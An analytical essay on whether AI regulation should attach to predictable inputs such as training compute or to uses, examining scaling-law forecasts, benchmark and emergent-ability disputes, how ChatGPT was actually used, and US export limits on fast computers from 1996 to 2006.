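# Regulating predictable inputs when the uses of AI cannot be foreseen

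## Input-based rules, use-based rules and the argument from predictability

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) can apply to what goes into a system or to what people do with it. The choice matters most for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, including ones the developer never planned. A company that trains such a model knows beforehand roughly how much computing power the training will take and what it will cost. It does not know whether customers will use the model to draft letters, screen job applicants or look for security flaws in a bank's software. Some lawmakers have therefore based rules on computing power. Others have based them on use, and some laws combine the two.

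An input-based rule imposes duties once a measured ingredient of a technology, such as computing power, spending or tonnage, passes a set amount. In many countries, for example, a motorcyclist needs a higher class of licence once the engine exceeds a certain size, whatever the motorcycle is used for. A use-based rule imposes duties when someone puts a technology to a named use. A car owner can drive relatives on an ordinary licence but usually needs a taxi licence to carry strangers for money in the same car. An AI equivalent would be a rule for any software that screens job applicants, however small its model.

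Both definitions concern the trigger, the fact that brings someone under a rule. A legislature can choose the trigger separately from the duties that the rule imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a trigger that depends on the company, for instance its yearly spending on AI research, and leave open how strict the duties should be. Research spending is also an input, but it is counted for a whole firm instead of a single model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list other possible triggers: a developer's headcount, the cost of training, a model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and the number of its users. AI laws so far have usually used training compute as the input.

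### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress that this is a total and not a speed. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training when they wrote, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

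To train a language model, developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token better. That gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which comes to two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is

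6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training GPT-3 in a week would take nearly 1,700 A100 chips running at full rated speed, which chips do not sustain in practice. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold (a dividing line stated as an amount of training compute) of 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times the amount used to train GPT-3.

The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which trains it by trial and reward. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually about 1 per cent of pretraining compute and advised regulators to count pretraining alone. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that all the later stages together make up 10 to 20 per cent of total compute. They also asked whether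 to count the compute that generates artificial training text, and whether to count lost work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. None of this changes a figure's order of magnitude, but the answers could decide whether the law applies to a company whose model is close to a legal threshold.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses perplexity, which carries the same information on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The test material has to be new to the model, so OpenAI uses a fixed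 sample of its own code that it holds out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. In the classic results the fit is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion, provided that size and data grow in step. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, the loss falls by about 11 per cent each time.

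### Collingridge's dilemma

People struggled to regulate technologies with unknown effects long before AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know about the harms, but as Collingridge wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, firms have sunk money into the technology and other technologies have come to depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

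Collingridge's main remedy was for societies to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse, rather than to forecast better. This meant keeping several technical options open, choosing many small units over a few very large ones, and avoiding high fixed costs where nobody can say what a mistake would cost to fix. This advice can apply to rules as well as power stations.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and argues that the first half of the dilemma assumes too much, because a new technology can do harm in an old way. If an unfamiliar factory process gives off a known pollutant, regulators can measure the flow and already understand what it does. As Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." By his account, most of the major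 regulatory successes of those decades were of this kind. Regulators still often acted late (millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up), but not because they lacked knowledge.

Parson also acknowledges limits to this reply. Flows of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, could be measured well before chemists discovered in the 1970s that these gases destroy the ozone layer, but the measurements did not reveal the harm. Parson sees a different problem with technologies that enable a wide range of uses, because their risk depends on how people respond to them, and lists AI among the technologies too diffuse to define well. The reply therefore supports a limit on a chemical of known toxicity much better than it supports a limit on computation.

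### The argument from predictability

Anyone who proposes a compute threshold is making an argument much like Parson's reply, applied to AI: the technology is new, but one of its ingredients is countable and follows a trend. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) provided the basis for this argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They observed that a model's loss improves predictably with the resources used in training, while its specific abilities, and the requests people will make of it, remain hard to predict. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so its skill at that task can improve suddenly while its average performance improves slowly. And because users can type in anything, some abilities stay unknown until somebody asks for them.

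From there to a rule takes four steps:

1. Lawmakers can forecast the inputs to AI systems, above all training compute.
2. They cannot forecast the uses of those systems, or the harms that will follow.
3. A rule made in advance has to attach to something known in advance.
4. So the rule should attach to inputs.

How far the first two steps hold is an empirical question, and the years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT provide a test. The third step is ambiguous because "in advance" can mean years ahead, when a legislature writes the law, or before release, when a developer can still act. The second sense depends on when a quantity first becomes measurable, which Bommasani and colleagues call its determination time. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can get test results only once a model exists and user numbers only after people have started using it. Compute would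 keep this advantage even if nobody could predict next year's figures.

Step 3 is also overstated if it means that nobody can legislate on uses beforehand. Legislatures banned fraud without foreseeing every tool a fraudster might use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that identity fraud is already illegal when someone commits it with AI. But a legislature cannot list uses that nobody has thought of. Step 3 is therefore strongest where a harm would be too large, or too hard to undo, for legislatures to wait until it occurs.

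Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the short form of the argument omits a necessary premise, that the input tracks the harm. An AI company's office rent is probably easier to forecast than its training compute, but nobody would use rent to decide which models need testing for their ability to help with biological weapons.

Compute is a measurable proxy for the risk that a rule is meant to address. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect. On some tasks, models got worse with scale before they got better. Risk depends on much besides capability, such as how many people want to do harm and how well their targets can defend themselves. The overall correlation can also be weaker than any single one. In the simplest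 case, where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply, so three correlations of 0.8 each (an invented figure) would leave a correlation of only about 0.5 between compute and risk. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy". That does not rule out using it, since the law constantly relies on proxies. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, come under closer supervision, although size is only a rough guide to danger. Scholars have disagreed sharply about whether compute is a good enough proxy.

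The answer depends partly on what the rule does with the number, and step 4 is ambiguous about this. "Attach to inputs" may mean that the input triggers scrutiny, or that it determines the duties. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, a contaminant above a certain concentration leads to a more thorough assessment, which may find nothing wrong. By contrast, American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a product above that limit breaks the law without further assessment. The lead limit can be final because the lead itself does the harm.

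Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work in the first way, as an "initial filter". A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would largely determine which safeguards the law requires. In general, they think cruder proxies should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. They accept a few precautions from the start, such as protecting a model from theft during training, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, since a biased hiring tool, for example, is a problem at any size.

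Using compute as a filter is much easier to defend than letting compute alone decide everything, and readers can easily mistake support for the first for support for the second. Legislators have drawn broadly similar lines for computers, chemicals, crops and AI models, and four questions help to judge whether a given line made sense.

1. Was the input predictable? Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. Somebody who extrapolated from GPT-3 at that rate would have expected the largest models to reach 10^25 FLOP about two and a half years later. A forecast like this helps a legislator judge how soon a line will start to catch models. It carries no information about what those models will be good or bad for.

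2. Did the input track the harm? A line can fail in either direction, by catching harmless things above it or by missing dangerous ones below. The two failures do not cost the same, and they fall on different people.

3. What did crossing the line require? A misplaced line that leads to a form and a round of tests wastes some time and money. If the same line leads to a ban, the mistake is far more expensive.

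4. How did lawmakers keep the line up to date? Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. At that pace the same run costs $7 million after seven years, and much smaller firms come under the rule, which is a reason to raise the line. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, is a reason to lower it. Since both happen at once, a schedule of automatic increases will not do. Bommasani and colleagues would have lawmakers keep the power to replace the metric itself as well as the number. It also matters who can challenge the figure. Genus and Stirling recall that the findings of one dominant expert of the 1930s came to determine the limit for safe exposure to lead, and that the limit was wrong.

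## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT: what was forecast and what was not

The argument from predictability rests on the factual claims that people can forecast the inputs to AI systems and cannot forecast the uses and harms. Language models are a fair test of both claims, since researchers were publishing forecasts by 2020 and much of what they were forecasting has now happened. The claim about inputs holds up well for training compute and loss, but prices and test scores have been harder to forecast. The claim about uses and harms is too strong.

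### Loss

Four months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the curves on which much later forecasting rests. They trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, then measured each one's loss. As long as data did not run short and the model was a suitable size for the budget, loss followed

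L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the choice of tokens. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Design made little difference: a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A forecaster needed to know how much compute a developer would spend, and not much else. The exponent has lasted, too. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit this kind of curve put it near 0.05.

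The advice that came with the curves was later revised. For ten times as much computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and several of the largest models after GPT-3 were trained on about as much text as it was, roughly 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) then used more than 400 training runs to show that size and text should grow at the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computation. The paper attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model and which developers lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for all models, so the losses they measured partway through were worse than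 a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved. They had also worked mostly with much smaller models.

One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used was to fit a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a model and too little text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later attempt to reconstruct the data, disputes the claimed precision of this fit. To test their conclusion, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but made it a quarter of the size and used over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven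 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new method of allocating training compute reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for the largest models of 2022. The forecast trend was therefore right, but the earlier view of how best to allocate compute was wrong. A legal threshold set in FLOP in 2020 would have let better models stay below it two years later.

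GPT-4 was a harder test, because OpenAI made its forecast before it knew the result. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without looking at any partial results, it predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming skill, as measured by HumanEval, a set of short problems that a model passes by writing a Python function that works. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would pass. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most of the groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

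The method only works on problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, given enough attempts, because success rates of zero provide nothing to extrapolate from. It therefore cannot forecast skills that small models lack altogether, which are the ones a regulator would most want to be warned about. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 Technical Report that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth, and the report contains no advance forecast of that improvement.

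### Compute and cost

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. Training costs have risen more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because a dollar buys more computation each year.

A legislator could have used this trend to forecast training compute well. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 implies a largest training run of 1.5 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This match makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, since the growth rates come partly from data on these same models.

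Small differences in the growth rate also compound. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the doubling time for compute at seven months, while Epoch AI's dashboard currently puts it at 5.2 months. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies compute by about 380 and the faster one by about 3,000. There are also reasons to expect the pace to change. Epoch AI calculates that about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, though they could respond by using more chips at once.

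A legislator also needs to know how many models a compute threshold will cover, which is much less certain than the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Although that date was only 19 months away, the projections ranged from about 10 models in the cautious scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one. The central projection for 2030 exceeded 200. The range is wide mainly because the projections depend on business more than computing, in particular on guesses about how much companies will invest and how many of them will keep up with the leader.

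It is also hard for outsiders to establish how much compute was used to train a particular model. OpenAI did not publish the figure for GPT-4, and the 90 per cent interval around Epoch AI's estimate runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, which includes the European Union's threshold of 10^25. OpenAI presumably knows the figure, so it could comply with a duty to notify, but a regulator would need the company's records to check it.

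The price of using AI has fallen steeply, though the rate depends heavily on what is measured. In a September 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in mathematics, science and games of skill. From 2023, that cost fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from tenfold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the level of performance. One study found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.23-fold fall on another. Using the wrong one of those two rates to forecast prices three years ahead would produce an error of more than 400-fold. Such errors matter for predicting how widely AI will be used, because many more people will use it for a task at a tenth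 of a cent than at a dollar.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks make poor long-term yardsticks because models soon score close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their assumption is that

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. Each model has one capability number. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a slope that reflects how varied its problems are. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can work out all the numbers together, much as a chess federation can rate players who have never met.

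On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028 and converted the result into task length. They estimated that a model could then complete tasks that take a person 17 weeks of work, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even a straight-line trend on an index can therefore leave much uncertain about what a model will be able to do. Models also have specialised strengths that a single rating does not capture. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall rating, and worse on one that used images.

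Progress on the index has also sped up. Epoch AI, which keeps a rescaled version of the index, found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Only 17 models held the top score in the period studied, so the increase in pace could be anything from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Extending the earlier trend to the end of 2025 would have given a forecast about 12 points too low, which is nearly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The connection is loose, since the best-fitting date for the change is five months before OpenAI released the first of these models. Newer data on Epoch AI's dashboard show a similar difference, with a rise of 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, against 6 for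 models without that training. Training compute still fits a single growth rate from 2020 onwards, so a regulator watching compute alone would have had no sign of the change.

People who forecast AI benchmark scores have mostly guessed too low. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest, and he scored it a year later in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it reached 50. On MMLU they had expected 57 per cent, and Chinchilla scored 67.5. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and checked the early results in 2025. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions,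 had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and AI specialists had given it 8.6 per cent.

### The dispute over abrupt skills

Single skills are much harder to forecast than loss. Ganguli and colleagues, who drew the distinction between smooth loss and abrupt skills, gave three examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8 per cent, and at 175 billion it was 80 per cent. Versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored little better than chance on MMLU, while the full model scored 60 per cent. When Google doubled the size of a model that writes programs, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

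Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In one case, experts misjudged what scale would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying another kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but was trained with about eight times the compute, later scored above chance.

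Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo think most of these jumps come from the marking. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model that improves smoothly at choosing each token. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer, each digit is one token, and the marker gives a point only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a point is the chance of getting one digit right, multiplied by itself ten times. With invented figures for five models of increasing size:

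| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

The middle column rises by one digit each time. The last column stays near zero at first, then rises sharply, reaching 90 at 99 per cent accuracy per digit. A researcher with only a hundred test questions would probably record zero for the smallest model and conclude that it cannot add.

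Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this on real models. When they marked GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by how many corrections each answer needed, the jump disappeared. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing mark. The researchers also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests and the source of many of the claimed cases, and found that more than 92 per cent of the abrupt skills there appeared under two ways of marking, both all-or-nothing.

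Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models assigned to correct answers improved well before the scores did. But they pointed out that this did not predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Some jumps also seem to be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at all below a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring method.

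The dispute matters less for regulation than it may seem, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that counts. An almost correct program for breaking into a bank's computers does not break in, though a skilled criminal might be able to repair it. A regulator could use a smooth measure, chosen in advance, to forecast the all-or-nothing score. OpenAI did this for HumanEval. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that for complicated tasks nobody may know which smooth measure to choose. CSET describes the record of earlier attempts to predict capabilities as "decidedly mixed". Ho and colleagues can predict many benchmark scores fairly well from a model's overall rating, but they too note that forecasting is especially hard before a score starts to rise steeply.

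### What people did with the models

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, listed some beneficial uses: completing code and prose, helping with grammar, writing stories for games, improving search engines and answering questions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it called the product a research preview and said it wanted feedback.

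By July 2025 about 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to sort a large sample of conversations by topic for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Nearly 80 per cent were about practical guidance, looking for information, or writing, and only 4.2 per cent of messages were about programming. The share of messages unrelated to paid work grew from 53 to 73 per cent in a year. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI published with the polling firm Ipsos in August 2026, one in five said that AI now did work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

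OpenAI's 2020 list covers much of this, partly because "answering questions" covers almost anything. But it did not show how common each use would be, which matters for a use-based rule. Relationships and personal reflection made up just 1.9 per cent of messages in the ChatGPT study, but at 18 billion messages a week, that is about 340 million a week.

Even businesses that adapted GPT-3 for a single purpose did not foresee all its uses. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that with the right words they could get it to discuss any subject, so a product with one declared purpose gave them access to the whole model. A rule for games would have applied to AI Dungeon but would not have covered most of what it could do.

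The same researchers also tested a use that they think nobody should adopt. They gave language models descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent of COMPAS, a risk-scoring system built for that job. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's.

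### Harms foreseen in kind

People did forecast harms, which is a good objection to the claim that nobody could. Brown and colleagues warned in 2020 of misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays and abuse of legal processes. By early 2022, Ganguli and colleagues could cite work on disinformation and on models that repeat private information from their training text. They also found that models' output became steadily more toxic (rude or disrespectful) as the models got larger. OpenAI foresaw risks for GPT-4 including bias, disinformation, over-reliance, privacy and cybersecurity. A year later, Scharre added fake pornographic images and help with chemical or biological attacks.

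These lists of possible harms cover most of what legislators now worry about, which contradicts the plain claim that the uses of AI cannot be foreseen. Lawmakers did not need to know about ChatGPT to ask developers to test whether a model helps with phishing. The lists deserve only cautious credit, though, because a long list is bound to include some harms that occur, and no one counts the misses. They also give no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them the way Steinhardt scored the benchmark forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did ask for probabilities of AI catastrophe, but for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so those forecasts cannot be scored yet.

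The lists gave no indication of timing, scale or form. A headteacher who read the GPT-3 paper in 2020 could have learned that machine-written essays were coming, but not that the school would need to rethink homework in the winter of 2022. Compute forecasts give a rough date for the next, larger model but no indication of which harm to expect from it. A regulator could reasonably use the lists to decide what to test for and the compute trend to decide when to test. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler want, and it requires much weaker assumptions than the full argument from predictability.

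Scharre argues that because compute is growing and specific skills are hard to predict, waiting for concrete harms will almost certainly mean regulating too late. This is hard to dispute for help with biological weapons, but much less convincing for essays students write with AI, since a school can change its exams within a year. Some harms were listed in advance only under names too vague to act on. In OpenAI's list for GPT-4, the entry closest to the later trouble with companion chatbots is "over-reliance", which could equally describe a lawyer who fails to check a citation.

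## American export limits on fast computers, 1990s to 2006

In the 1990s the US Commerce Department could forecast how fast computers would become, because chipmakers told it their plans, but it could not know what a foreign buyer would do with a fast one. The same machine could forecast the weather, break codes or simulate a nuclear explosion, and the seller often could not tell which use the buyer intended. The department therefore licensed computer exports mainly by speed, with different limits for different countries. Between 1996 and 2002, it raised the speed limit for civilian sales to China, Russia and some fifty other countries 27-fold.

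### How exporters rated a computer

The department counted speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Unlike training compute, this was a rate. It was theoretical because exporters worked it out from a machine's design, without running a program. The formula appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the office within the department that handled the licences. It has three steps:

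1. Take the number of additions or multiplications that each processor can perform, in millions per second. A processor that handles only whole numbers gets credit for a third of its additions.
2. Multiply by 1/3 + w/96, where w is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 64-bit numbers the multiplier is 1, and for 32-bit numbers it is 2/3.
3. Add up the processors that work together, fastest first, with a discount on all but the first. If they have separate memories, the second to the thirty-second count at up to 75 per cent, and any beyond the 256th at up to 30 per cent.

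For example, four 500-MTOPS processors with separate memories, linked by purpose-built hardware, have a combined rating of

500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500 = 1,625 MTOPS.

Four 500-MTOPS processors in one computer had a combined rating just above 1,500 MTOPS, the speed at which the 1994 rule defined a supercomputer (up from 195). But the rule did not add up processors joined by an ordinary local network, so the same four processors in four networked desktop computers counted as four separate 500-MTOPS machines.

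An exporter could calculate the rating before selling anything. If a manufacturer claimed in a brochure that its processors could work simultaneously, the bureau assumed that they could. However, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, pointed out in a 1998 report that a higher rating meant more raw speed but not necessarily better performance on a given application.

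### Country tiers and rising limits

In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted every country into one of four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, could buy computers of any speed. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to Tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland, South Africa and much of Latin America. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, which the United States accused of supporting terrorism, could buy essentially nothing.

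Most of the arguments were about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters could generally sell computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS to these countries without a licence, but always needed one above 7,000. Between those speeds, they needed a licence only if the buyer was military or worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The rule therefore regulated the input at the low and high ends of the range and its use in the middle.

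The table gives the highest speed, in MTOPS, that an exporter could ship without a licence.

| In force from | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| 23 January 2000 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| 10 March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| 14 August 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
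| 13 October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 19 January 2001 | no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | no limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 1999 figures come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). The 2000 figures come from a Federal Register notice of March 2000 and the bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The 2001 figures come from the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, and the last increase is in the GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

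The civilian limit for Tier 3 stayed the same for three and a half years and then rose twelvefold in less than 18 months. Over the six years, it doubled about every 15 months on average.

### Faster chips and clusters

The limits rose because ordinary computers kept reaching them. The GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists manufacturers' ratings for chips on sale that October. A 400-megahertz Motorola G4 was rated at 2,469 MTOPS and an AMD Athlon at 2,130, so either chip alone exceeded the military limit. A machine with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon chips reached 8,983 MTOPS, above the old civilian limit of 7,000.

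Intel expected machines with four of its next Xeon chips to reach 6,250 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) by July 2000, and machines with eight to reach 12,251. In July 1999 the government announced limits just above these figures, 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. Officials had forecast computer speeds accurately and set the limits at the level they expected ordinary machines to reach a year later. They had little choice, because civilian buyers in China and Russia could already import single chips of up to 1,900 MTOPS and most of the other parts needed to build four- and eight-chip machines themselves.

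A simple calculation shows how long a fixed limit lasts. Suppose officials set it at eight times the speed of an ordinary one-chip computer, and speeds double every 18 months. One-chip computers then reach the limit after

1.5 years × log₂(8) = 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 years.

If speeds double every 18 months, a limit ten times higher would last only about five years longer. Machines with several chips would reach that limit much sooner. On the GAO's figures, an eight-chip Xeon machine was seven times as fast as a one-chip machine, and going from seven times the one-chip speed to eight times takes 1.5 × log₂(8/7) years, or about three and a half months.

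Clusters, groups of cheap computers that split a calculation over a network, were a worse problem because the rating formula ignored them. According to the GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the Tier 3 limit announced that August. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

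Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. But a government with enough skilled staff could do this work, and the Los Alamos officials thought the expertise to build clusters existed worldwide, including in China and India. When the bureau raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, it cited clusters of personal computers as one reason.

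### A desktop computer and a games console

Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer used the Motorola chip. At its launch in 1999, Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs boasted that the government classed it as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to over 50 countries, as Freethink recounts in *When the Mac was a “munition”*. Apple then ran a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the machine.

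Much of this was marketing. The bureau had deleted the word "supercomputer" from its regulations in 1996. By the time the GAO listed the chip, civilian buyers in Tier 3 could have machines of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. Apple could therefore sell a Power Mac to a school in India after notifying the bureau on the form used for licence applications and waiting ten days for objections. A sale to the Indian army needed a licence until January 2000, when the military limit rose to 6,500 MTOPS. The speed limit had caught a harmless product, but most civilian sales required only a form and a short wait.

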